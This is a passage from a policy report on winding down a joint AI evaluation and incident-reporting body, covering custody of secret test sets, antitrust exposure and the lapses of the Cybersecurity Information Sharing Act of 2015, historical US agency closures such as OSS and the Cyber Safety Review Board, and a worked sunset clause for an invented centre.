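or about 7 percentage points. The gap of 20 points is nearly three standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. The model has probably seen the published half. This works only if the body divides the questions at random, because staff who publish the easier ones would create a gap themselves.

The custodian of the secret half should not depend on the companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI, a research group, acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and it sensibly kept a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. A closing body should also put such promises in writing and log everyone who opens the files.

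Test questions about building weapons need stricter treatment, because the questions and model answers could help someone build one. The body should not publish even a sample. It should transfer the questions and answers to a government office with cleared staff, or destroy them under an approved schedule if no such office will keep them up to date.

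## Legal protections that expire with the body

Companies are more willing to share incident reports and test results with a joint body when they have legal protection for doing so. Some of that protection comes from laws and agreements that have their own end dates, so a developer can lose it when the body closes or while the body is still operating.

### Why competing developers want legal cover

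Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh a joint project's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those that fix prices or divide markets. Two developers that warn each other about a stolen password run little risk, but if they agree to postpone their next models, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damages. A law on joint research reduces this to the actual damages for ventures that notify the government, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial.

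Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide that competition is harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

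In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. On 18 September a plaintiff filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow down. An AI-written analysis published by Hetzscholdt (2026), *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, suggests that the suit is weakest in showing that such a recent pact has already harmed consumers.

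Sharing information carries legal risks besides antitrust. An incident log may contain customers' messages, which privacy law restricts a company from passing on. A company that shares its lawyer's account of a breach can lose the right to keep that account out of court. Anything a company gives the government might become public through a Freedom of Information Act request or reach a regulator that can fine the company.

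These risks seem to reduce cooperation without stopping it. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of collaboration, and that legal review discourages busy researchers from asking. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information through the Frontier Model Forum about attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' answers. They were unsure at the time what they could lawfully share, according to a Bloomberg report that the International Center for Law & Economics cites. The companies' complaints deserve some caution, since an antitrust exemption would be useful to them for other reasons.

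### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The best recent example of expiring legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that voluntarily share technical information about computer attacks and ways to stop them.

| Protection | What it does |
|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption | Lets private companies exchange threat information and help one another against attacks |
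| Immunity from lawsuits | Covers companies that monitor their systems or share information as the act allows |
| Legal privilege | Lets a company share with the government without giving up its right to keep legal advice confidential |
| Exemption from disclosure | Keeps what companies share with the government out of reach of public records requests |
| Limit on regulatory use | Stops agencies from using shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities |

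The protections come with conditions. Companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat, and the act doesn't permit them to fix prices or exchange customer lists. The act covers only some of the information an AI safety body would handle. The address of a server that hackers used to steal model weights would be covered, but a finding that a model can help design a virus probably would not.

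If the act lapses, companies may still share information, but ordinary law applies to anything they share after that. Mayer Brown (2025) and A&O Shearman explained this to clients around the time of the first expiry. The antitrust risk probably changes least, because the Justice Department and the FTC had announced in 2014, before the act existed, that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agency policy could not replace the immunity from lawsuits or the exemption from disclosure, because an agency can't waive other people's right to sue or request records.

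Congress gave the act an end date of 30 September 2025 and has since extended it three times, leaving two gaps.

| Dates | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | Original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | No extension before a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Extension in the bill that ended the shutdown |
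| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | Extension ran out |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Extension in a spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Extension in a stopgap spending law |

The last extension passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, but as part of a bill to fund the whole government (ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*). The White House wanted a ten-year renewal (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

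The House's annual defence bill would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress to keep the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version of the bill in July, citing military action against Iran and its cost. On 3 December 2026, with eight days left, Senate leaders were still negotiating a package that might combine the defence bill with government funding (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Congress could still pass a long renewal, pass another short one or let the law lapse a third time.

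Nobody appears to have published a count of exchanges before, during and after the lapses, so claims about the damage rest mainly on warnings from lawyers and industry. GAO found in July 2025 that the act's implementation had helped sharing, according to Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*, but that finding predates the first lapse and so doesn't measure its effect.

Counting the threat indicators that companies share could also give a misleading picture of what legal protection does. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators passing through the government's automated sharing system fell by 93 per cent from 2020 to 2022, partly because a major contributor had stopped using it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force throughout. Legal protection makes sharing safer for companies,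 but it doesn't give them a reason to share or a system that works.

Short renewals probably do most of their harm by making it difficult to plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that companies can't easily tell whether they can rely on the act in the long term. This uncertainty already affects Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, which pairs companies with government agencies to find and patch vulnerabilities. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the programme depended on the act and would be "fundamentally at risk" without it, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Gold Eagle could lose its legal protections because of a dispute about free speech or Iran, even if everyone wanted it to continue.

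### What the saving clause protects

A saving clause keeps legal protections in force for acts done before a law expires. The 2015 act has one, reproduced in Justia's *6 U.S.C. § 1510* (2019). Under it, the act's provisions "shall continue in effect" for any action the act authorised that occurred before the expiry, and for information obtained through such an action.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, exchanged warnings around the first expiry. The table shows their position as the law stood during the lapse.

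| Date | Event | Does the act protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | A sends B the address of a server that hackers are using | Yes |
| 6 October 2025 | A customer sues A for sending that warning | Yes, A keeps its immunity for what it did in September |
| 7 October 2025 | B forwards the September warning to C | Unclear |
| 8 October 2025 | A sends B the address of a second server, which it found that morning | No |

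It is unclear whether the clause covers the third event, because the information is old but B's forwarding of it is new. B could argue that the clause preserves the act's rules for the information, including permission to share it. A cautious lawyer would advise B to wait, which could leave C exposed to an attack that two of its rivals already knew about.

The clause preserves duties as well as protections because it continues the act's "provisions", not just its immunities. B must therefore keep following the act's limits on how it uses the September warning. If the clause had saved only the immunities, B would have been free of those limits on the day the act expired.

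Congress later complicated the fourth event by renewing the statute in February 2026. Inside Privacy explains that the renewal only changed the statute's end date. The amended text describes one unbroken period from December 2015, so it appears to cover the October warning, and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, on the law firm Wiley's blog, describes the renewal as retroactive. This helps A if someone sues now, but A had to decide on 8 October without knowing that Congress would renew the law this way.

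### Other ways to limit legal cover

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies were reluctant to discuss the problem because an incorrect statement could lead to a lawsuit. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which President Clinton signed in October 1998, limited liability for statements made in good faith and gave companies a temporary antitrust exemption for sharing information and making repairs together.

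The US antitrust exemption for Y2K cooperation applied only to conduct before 14 July 2001, about eighteen months after the date change, which left time to repair failures that appeared late. Because the protection depended on when companies acted, they could still rely on it in a lawsuit filed in 2002, without a separate saving clause. The exemption excluded agreements to fix prices or output, so similar wording wouldn't protect AI developers that agreed to delay their models.

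Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows companies to cooperate much more closely, under much stricter supervision. If the president finds a threat to national defence or preparedness, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies. Participants who stay within the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the same purpose, and officials attend and record the meetings. The government can end an agreement at any time, which immediately removes protection for any later acts.

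During COVID-19, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to set up an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. The agreement took effect on 17 August 2020 and let competing manufacturers and distributors discuss shortages under the agency's supervision. Section 708 agreements expire after five years unless officials renew them, so this one had until August 2025. Section 708 itself is permanent, although Congress has to keep renewing much of the rest of the Act. This is a good model for AI because officials can set up a new agreement in the next emergency without waiting for Congress, and each agreement expires unless renewed.

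The Department of Homeland Security set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in 2006 so that officials could talk privately with companies that run power grids, banks, water systems and other essential services. The department exempted the council from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which would otherwise have required many of its meetings to be open to the public. The council gave no general immunity from antitrust law or lawsuits.

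Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended the council in March 2025. Companies could still report attacks under the 2015 act, but they had lost an established way to discuss sensitive problems with officials as a group. Less than seven months later, the 2015 act lapsed too. Nobody seems to have planned the two losses together, and an AI body that relies on several legal protections could have the same problem. Its founders should list each protection with its end date and the official who can revoke it.

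### Businesses that wanted to keep cooperating

Legal protection that lasts too long is also dangerous. During the First World War, the War Industries Board decided which factories got scarce materials and negotiated prices with committees of businessmen. The Justice Department postponed several major antitrust cases. At the armistice in November 1918, many companies expected prices to collapse as military orders stopped.

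The historian Robert Himmelberg found in *The War Industries Board and the Antitrust Question in November 1918* (1965) that some businessmen wanted the government to keep supporting prices and to relax antitrust law, and that they had sympathisers within the board. President Wilson let the board close at the end of the year anyway. In December, a large business conference in Atlantic City called for changes to the antitrust laws so that companies could continue to cooperate.

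In early 1919 the Commerce Department created an Industrial Board under George Peek, a former War Industries Board official, to negotiate prices with industry. The government's railroad administration refused to pay the steel price the board had agreed to, and the board collapsed within months. In a later book, Himmelberg followed the campaign to weaken antitrust law through the 1920s and up to the National Recovery Administration of 1933, which let industries write their own codes of competition. The Supreme Court struck down that system in 1935.

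The War Industries Board closed promptly, so a sunset clause would have made little difference. Its history shows that companies may value cooperation for reasons unrelated to the emergency, and will ask for it again under another name. AI developers that agree to slow down might make the world safer, but they would also save money on computing and worry less about a rival overtaking them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or the commercial benefits mattered more to the companies.

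### The debate about an AI exemption

Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies would be writing the rules for everyone.

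Others doubted that developers need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited them to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under President Biden, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Writing in *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

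Supporters of clearer protection mostly worry that uncertainty discourages useful work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, and looks for ways to allow them without abandoning the core principles of competition law. A March 2026 Lawfare article suggested modelling a new law on the cybersecurity exemption. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, wants a safe harbour that also covers hallucinations, the false statements that models make (*CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*). That goes too far, because developers ought to compete on reliability.

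Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One argued that when a measure is no longer useful, agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. That also makes guidance less dependable. In July 2026 the Justice Department relaunched its business review letters, which tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026). These letters also don't prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

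Guidance is probably enough to deal with the antitrust risk of exchanging technical warnings. Agreements to delay a release are different, because the 2014 cybersecurity policy doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the timing of their products. A government that wants such agreements should authorise them by statute or under section 708 and supervise them.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed in July 2026, would exempt good-faith exchanges about serious AI security risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit training and release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. The companies would have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose, with any other purpose playing no more than an "insubstantial"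 part. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

The bill has some good safeguards, but companies could begin without the department's approval, and the public couldn't obtain their notices. It has no maximum length for an agreed delay, no sunset clause and no saving clause. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had separately tried to put an exemption into defense legislation.

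### Rules for drafting

Legal protection for sharing technical warnings should pass to the body's successor without a gap, because that work continues. But companies' permission to delay releases together should end no later than the body itself.

The saving clause should permanently protect past exchanges, no matter when someone sues or requests the records. Protection should depend on the date of the conduct, as in the Year 2000 act, and the clause should also preserve the duties attached to shared information. One more sentence could solve the problem in the example above by allowing recipients to forward an old warning to anyone who needs it to stop an attack.

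New coordination should stop at a stated time on a stated date, even under an agreement the companies signed earlier. Suppose a body closes on 30 June 2028, and on 1 June two developers agreed to hold back their models until 1 September. The law should protect what they did in June. From 1 July, each company must decide for itself whether to release its model, and either may still choose to wait. Without this rule, companies could sign a five-year agreement on the body's last day and claim the saving clause protected all of it.

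A ban on commercial use of shared information should outlast the body. A developer that learns of a flaw in a rival's unreleased model could use the information to time its own launch or win over the rival's customers. The recipient should let only security and safety staff see the information, log who has seen it, and lose its legal protection if it misuses it. The company that supplied the information in good faith should keep its protection, since it can't control what a rival does.

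Finally, the law should allow for an incident that is still open on the closing date. Legal protection could continue for up to 90 days, matching the one-time extension that the response team can receive for such an incident. It should apply only to technical information and help with the named incident, and companies should notify the Justice Department within a day of using it. Companies that believe a joint delay is still necessary after the closing date should have to ask the government for a new agreement.

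## How closures fail, and the early signs

A body can close too quickly, lose a skill that the government later needs again, or close with an investigation unfinished. It can also stay open in law without the people or money to do its work. There is a well-documented American case of each, and most had some warning signs.

### Eleven days to close the Office of Strategic Services

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS) was America's main wartime spy agency. Under General William Donovan, it ran agents abroad, supported guerrillas behind enemy lines and employed analysts to study foreign countries. Donovan wanted a permanent agency to follow it. In September 1944, the Bureau of the Budget warned him that OSS itself would close after the war.

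OSS closed faster than either Donovan or the bureau expected. On 25 August 1945, days after Japan agreed to surrender, Donovan told the bureau that he would finish the liquidation by January or February, and the bureau's staff were also planning a gradual closure. Within three days, Truman or his senior advisers decided to dissolve OSS almost immediately. Truman signed the order on 20 September, and it took effect on 1 October. Warner's *Salvage and Liquidation* says even that date was an oversight. Officials had written 1 October into an early draft, and nobody changed it.

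Donovan therefore had eleven days to dismantle an organisation with more than half its staff overseas. The table uses memoranda in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1945-1950, Emergence of the Intelligence Establishment*.

| Date (1945) | Organisation | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | OSS | 10,390 |
| 1 October | Analysts and presentation staff moved to the State Department | 1,332 |
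| 1 October | Everyone else, moved to the War Department | 9,058 |
| 19 October | War Department group | 7,640 |
| 2 November | War Department group | 6,447 |
| 1 December (forecast) | War Department group | 1,913 |

The Budget Bureau split OSS because it wanted the State Department to lead a new intelligence system, with the analysts as its core. But the State Department had no clear plan for them. On 2 October a congressman asked Brigadier General John Magruder, Donovan's deputy for intelligence, what would happen to the analysts, and Magruder said he didn't really know. The following spring the department scattered them among its regional offices.

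The War Department was supposed to salvage what it could from the rest of OSS and liquidate the remainder. On 26 September, with five days left, Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy told Magruder to keep the espionage and counterespionage branches running as a new Strategic Services Unit. Truman's order let the secretary of war choose when to liquidate OSS's activities, and McCloy took this as permission to wait.

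The unit survived, but its executive officer later recalled that it was so busy discharging thousands of people that autumn that collecting intelligence more or less stopped. In October the House voted to cut $2 million from a closure budget of $10.5 million, and Magruder reported that the money would run out on 1 January. He needed $625,000 a month after that to preserve the unit. A State Department official hesitated to approve positions for its staff at American missions abroad because their work might end within weeks. Congress eventually restored the money.

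In January 1946 Truman created the Central Intelligence Group, which started taking over the Strategic Services Unit that summer. Congress replaced the group with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947. Less than two years after closing OSS, the government again had a central agency for both espionage and analysis.

Clark Clifford, an aide to Truman, later complained that the president had closed OSS "prematurely, abruptly, and unwisely". Warner, a CIA staff historian, is more sympathetic. Congress and the public wanted a quick demobilisation, and many OSS personnel had served in commando, guerrilla or propaganda units that had no peacetime role. Truman also disliked Donovan and had received a scathing report on OSS. These are good reasons for closing OSS and releasing most of its people, but they don't explain why it had to happen in eleven days. According to *Postlude to War*, a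 history of the wartime government, officials from 28 agencies already sat on a committee to coordinate plans for the return to peace.

OSS's espionage branches survived largely because McCloy interpreted an order generously. An AI safety body shouldn't have to rely on such luck. Its founding rules could require at least 90 days between the decision to close it and the closure. They should also give the liquidator explicit power to keep each function running until a successor takes it over or a named official decides in writing to end it. The warning sign in 1945 was that the closing date was moved up by months and nobody revised the handover plan to match.

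### The Recovery Operations Center

In 2009 Congress created a board of inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, to oversee economic stimulus spending. That October the board opened the Recovery Operations Center, where analysts combined government and commercial data to look for fraud. They checked one company that had received $6.4 million of stimulus money and found that a man behind it was the registered agent for 42 companies, 27 of them at the same vacant lot in Gary, Indiana.

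GAO's *Federal Spending Accountability* (2015) reports that over two fiscal years the centre researched about 1.7 million people and organisations associated with $36.4 billion in federal funds. Only some of that money would have involved fraud. More specific results are easier to judge. After Hurricane Sandy, the centre checked 104 recipients of debris-removal contracts worth $329 million, and its findings helped lead to three criminal investigations.

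Congress extended the board once, to 30 September 2015. A 2014 law allowed the Treasury to take over the centre's assets but did not require it to. The board gave the Treasury a transition plan in May 2014, and a year later Treasury officials told GAO they did not intend to take the assets. Their reasons show that a department can easily take over only a small part of a working team.

| Asset | Obstacle |
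|---|---|
| Staff | The Treasury would have to advertise the jobs and hire through open competition |
| Data | Each agency that owned data would have to sign a new agreement |
| Software | The Treasury would have to run a new competition for the contracts |
| Computers | They were ageing, and useless without the software contracts |
| Legal powers | Congress had not given the Treasury the board's law-enforcement authority |

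The other possible home for the centre was a council representing all the inspectors general. In 2013 the council had estimated that running the centre would cost about $10 million a year, a figure GAO did not verify. It expected only about $6.5 million in operating funds for the 2016 fiscal year. GAO suggested that Congress ask the council for a proposal to rebuild the centre's essential capabilities, but published this advice on 14 September 2015, sixteen days before the board closed. Large inspector general offices planned to build their own versions. Some smaller ones told GAO they couldn't afford to.

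Less than five years later, Congress needed the same capability. In March 2020 it created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) to oversee what became more than $5 trillion of relief spending. The committee had to build a new analytics centre while agencies were paying out the money. Its executive director, Ken Dieffenbach, told Route Fifty that an existing centre could have flagged problems with business loans and unemployment claims earlier (*Fraud-fighting oversight committee gets a life extension in Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’*, 2025). The new centre needed more than 130 data-sharing agreements, which Dieffenbach described as arduous to negotiate.

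By March 2026 the committee had contributed to more than 1,200 investigations with a potential fraud loss of $2.5 billion (PRAC, 2026). Its chair, Michael Horowitz, claimed that the committee's analytics tool had helped recover hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than Congress had spent on the committee (PRAC, 2025). He said this while the committee was asking Congress to preserve the centre, so the claim deserves some caution.

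Keeping the old centre open from October 2015 to March 2020 would have cost about $45 million, at $10 million a year. Dieffenbach testified that the committee had found more than $79 billion in potential pandemic fraud that checks before payment and cooperation between agencies could have prevented, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*. If that figure is right, a rough calculation suggests the centre would have paid for itself by stopping about one dollar in every 1,750 of that fraud.

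The comparison makes the closure look more foolish than it was. The $79 billion is potential fraud that investigators have not proved. The old centre mostly helped with investigations and did not routinely screen payments, and agencies in a hurry might have ignored its warnings in 2020. Nobody in 2015 knew that a pandemic was coming. Still, the required success rate is so low that keeping at least a small version would have been a good bet.

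The pandemic committee's leaders learned from this. They planned early to give their centre to the inspectors general's council, Federal News Network reported. Horowitz told Congress that it would be a "wasted opportunity" to let the tool expire as the old one had, according to MeriTalk. Congress nevertheless waited until July 2025, less than three months before the closing date, to extend the committee to September 2034. It also gave the committee $88 million and expanded its remit to cover programmes in that year's tax and spending law.

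This avoided another gap by postponing the question of a permanent home. The House Oversight Committee was still calling for a permanent solution in January 2026. Congress has more than seven years left to find one, but it could easily wait until the last summer before the deadline again.

For an AI testing body, the equivalent warning would be a possible successor that is allowed to take over the work but not required to. The founders should require that organisation to accept or refuse the work at least a year before closure. A refusal should go straight to the legislature, with the cost of each alternative. The body should also check early which staff contracts, data agreements and software licences it can legally transfer, because renegotiating them takes far longer than copying files.

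### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board brought together government officials and private experts, including a vice president of Google, to investigate major computer attacks. It was therefore more like a joint AI body than OSS or the fraud centre was. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year. Gizmodo notes that its subjects included Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, and the 2023 intrusions into Microsoft Exchange email accounts.

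In late 2024 the board began studying Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed the members of every advisory committee in the department. Some of the board's members had already resigned, including Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency whom Trump had fired in his first term.

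Huffman's memo gave the department's commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" as a reason for the dismissals, and Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) described them as part of a cost-cutting drive. A spokesperson was more political, saying the department would not tolerate committees whose agendas undermined national security, the president's programme or Americans' constitutional rights. Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, argued that new leaders should be free to appoint new members or decide whether the board was the best way to examine intrusions. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* covers both sides of the dispute.

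Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, feared that Trump would fill the board with loyalists and delay its unfinished investigation of Salt Typhoon. Mark Montgomery, who had directed a congressional commission on cybersecurity, said that losing the private experts could have practical consequences. A computer scientist who had worked with two of the department's committees predicted in a blog post, *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), that the new committees would tell Trump what he wanted to hear.

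Green's case for letting a new administration choose its advisers was reasonable, but it was much weaker as a reason to dismiss everyone in the middle of an investigation. The department could have let the members finish the Salt Typhoon review while it decided the board's future, which would have delayed the change by months at most.

Huffman invited the dismissed members to reapply, which suggested that the committees would continue. In March the department issued a notice ending discretionary advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). The board does not appear to have published any findings on Salt Typhoon. Other agencies kept working on the hackers, and in August 2025 the United States and a dozen other countries issued technical advice on detecting them, which is a different task from explaining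 why nine companies and their regulators failed to keep them out.

The same dismissals reached the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to a report by the journalist Eric Geller cited in *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs*. The department had set up the board in 2024, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and several other technology companies among its members, to advise on using AI safely in essential services such as power and water. The board had published a framework for this two months before the dismissals, so it probably lost less unfinished work than the cyber board.

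The pandemic committee survived similar treatment. That same month, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including those at five departments represented on the committee. Dieffenbach admitted that the firings were disruptive but told Route Fifty that the work had continued. The committee had its own staff, money and data, and its chair kept his post, whereas the cyber board depended much more heavily on its members.

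A joint AI body that investigates incidents should therefore have permanent investigators as well as well-known members. Its rules should name an organisation to receive the evidence if an investigation stops early, and require the investigators to deliver an interim report within 30 days. An official could still dismiss the members, but the inquiry's work would not be lost. Investigations due to finish after an election or a change of minister deserve special attention.

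### Bodies that exist only on paper

A government can also disable a body without closing it. This has happened more than once to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether American counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Congress created the board in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission recommended one, and in 2007 made it an independent agency with five members. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate did not confirm any replacements until August 2012.

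The privacy board therefore had a legal mandate but no members for more than four and a half years. The first four new members gave it a quorum, the minimum number it needs to act, but the law left hiring to the chair, who took office at the end of May 2013. About a week later, newspapers published Snowden's first leaks. The board then studied the telephone-records programme and, in January 2014, recommended ending it. We can't know whether it would have found problems with the programme earlier, but its rapid work afterwards suggests that the vacancies mattered.

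In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member when it needed three for a quorum. The board was statutory and its members had fixed terms, so making the Cyber Safety Review Board statutory, as some of its supporters wanted, might not have protected it either.

A body can also close because it loses its funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, then stopped funding it in 1995. The office closed that September, but Congress never repealed the law that established it. GAO later took on some similar work, so Congress regained part of the capability without reviving the office.

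A body that exists only on paper may be more dangerous than one that has plainly closed, because legislators may assume that someone is still doing its work. Vacancies are usually predictable well in advance, because terms of office have known end dates and budgets are public.

One remedy is to start the wind-down automatically if the body has lacked a quorum or an operating budget for 180 days. On its own, however, this rule would let a hostile minister end the body by refusing to appoint anyone, so its functions should pass to a named successor instead of lapsing. Until the transfer, permanent staff should have the power to receive reports and issue urgent warnings without a members' vote.

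### Reading the warning signs

These cases show how a closure can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often closures fail. All are American, and each was included because something went wrong and somebody documented it. Quiet, successful closures leave fewer records. Even the failures are open to dispute, since Warner thinks Truman's officials preserved the most valuable parts of OSS.

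A sign that appears before every known failure may also appear before many closures that go well. Suppose that 20 of 100 closures fail badly, and that a sign appears in 16 of those failures and in 32 of the 80 successes. Only a third of the 48 bodies that show the sign will fail. If a second, independent sign appears in the same proportions of failures and successes as the first, half of the bodies that show both will fail. These numbers are invented, because nobody has counted such signs across a large sample of closures.

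A warning sign is therefore a reason to investigate rather than a prediction. Checking takes much less effort than rebuilding a lost team, so a high rate of false alarms is acceptable. An outside auditor should check for the signs every three months during the body's last two years and publish the results. The thresholds in the table are suggestions.

| Observable sign | Likely failure | Response |
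|---|---|---|
| No successor has accepted the work a year before closure | Lost capability | Ask the legislature to choose and fund one |
| The closing date moves forward without a new handover plan | Abrupt closure | Keep essential functions running under the liquidator |
| The successor can't say who will do the work or how | Abrupt closure or lost capability | Begin paired work now, or find another successor |
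| More than a fifth of technical posts are vacant | Lost capability | Bring forward training and borrow staff |
| Agreements don't say who will own or receive the data | Lost capability | Renegotiate them, starting with the data that the successor needs first |
| An investigation will finish after the closing date or an election | Closure during an investigation | Copy the evidence to a named custodian and prepare an interim report |
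| One more departure would leave the body without a quorum | Formal survival | Fill the seat and give staff limited emergency powers |
| Money will run out before the legal closing date | Formal survival | Fund the remaining months or bring the transfer forward |
| Companies or other agencies stop making commitments beyond the next few weeks | Any of the four | Publish the closing date and the successor's name |

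## A worked sunset clause and closure timetable

The example in this section is the Joint Evaluation and Incident Centre, an invented body that tests the models of five frontier developers and receives their incident reports. It has 90 staff and a budget of $60 million a year. The government pays half, and each developer pays $6 million. A statute creates the centre because a voluntary agreement could not protect the developers from lawsuits. The centre's term is 24 months, including a six-month wind-down, and the legislature can extend the term once by 12 months. "Month 18" means the end of the eighteenth month after the centre opens.

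### The clause

1. *Trigger.* The wind-down starts at month 18 unless the legislature has voted to extend the centre. It starts earlier if the independent reviewer confirms that successors already do all the centre's work.
2. *Backstop date.* The centre closes at month 24, or at month 36 if the legislature has extended it. If a serious incident is open on that day, the minister may keep the people and powers needed to deal with it for up to 90 more days, once.
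3. *Independent review.* The national audit office publishes a review by month 15, with a separate recommendation for each function.
4. *Extension vote.* The legislature may extend the centre once, for 12 months, by a simple majority in a vote on that question alone. The developers have no vote.
5. *Successor.* The government's AI testing institute takes over evaluation, and the national cyber agency takes over incident reports. Each must accept or refuse in writing by month 12, and an acceptance must include a budget. If either refuses, the minister has 60 days to propose a replacement to the legislature.
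6. *Data.* By closure, the centre ends its access to the developers' models and returns or destroys any model weights. It gives its test questions, results and incident logs to the successors, which keep them for at least five years. Nobody may destroy material that a court or an investigation needs.
7. *Staff.* The director tells staff about the closure before anyone tells the press. Staff who stay until an outside reviewer accepts their finished work receive 20 per cent of a year's salary. Their duty of confidentiality continues, and the successors can enforce it.
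8. *Legal cover.* Legal protections, and the duties attached to them, continue for anything done before closure. Technical warnings to a successor have the same protection. Any permission for developers to delay models together ends when the centre closes.
9. *Liquidator.* At closure, an office in the finance ministry takes over the remaining contracts, debts and claims, and finishes within a year. The developers pay for this, and for the archive, through a closure reserve that they fund in equal shares in the first month.

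### The choices behind each line

Lines 1 and 2 rely on a fixed date because nobody can define the end of the danger from AI precisely enough to use it as a trigger. Choosing the length of the wind-down is harder. *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023) draws on interviews with about 25 people involved in six British closures. One project manager said that anything significant involving IT "will take at least a year". Ministers planned to finish abolishing the much larger Public Health England in April 2022, but administrative problems delayed the closure until October. Starting the work at month 18 would therefore leave only six months, which is too short. Line 5 requires the successors to commit at month 12, which gives them a year to move the computer systems.

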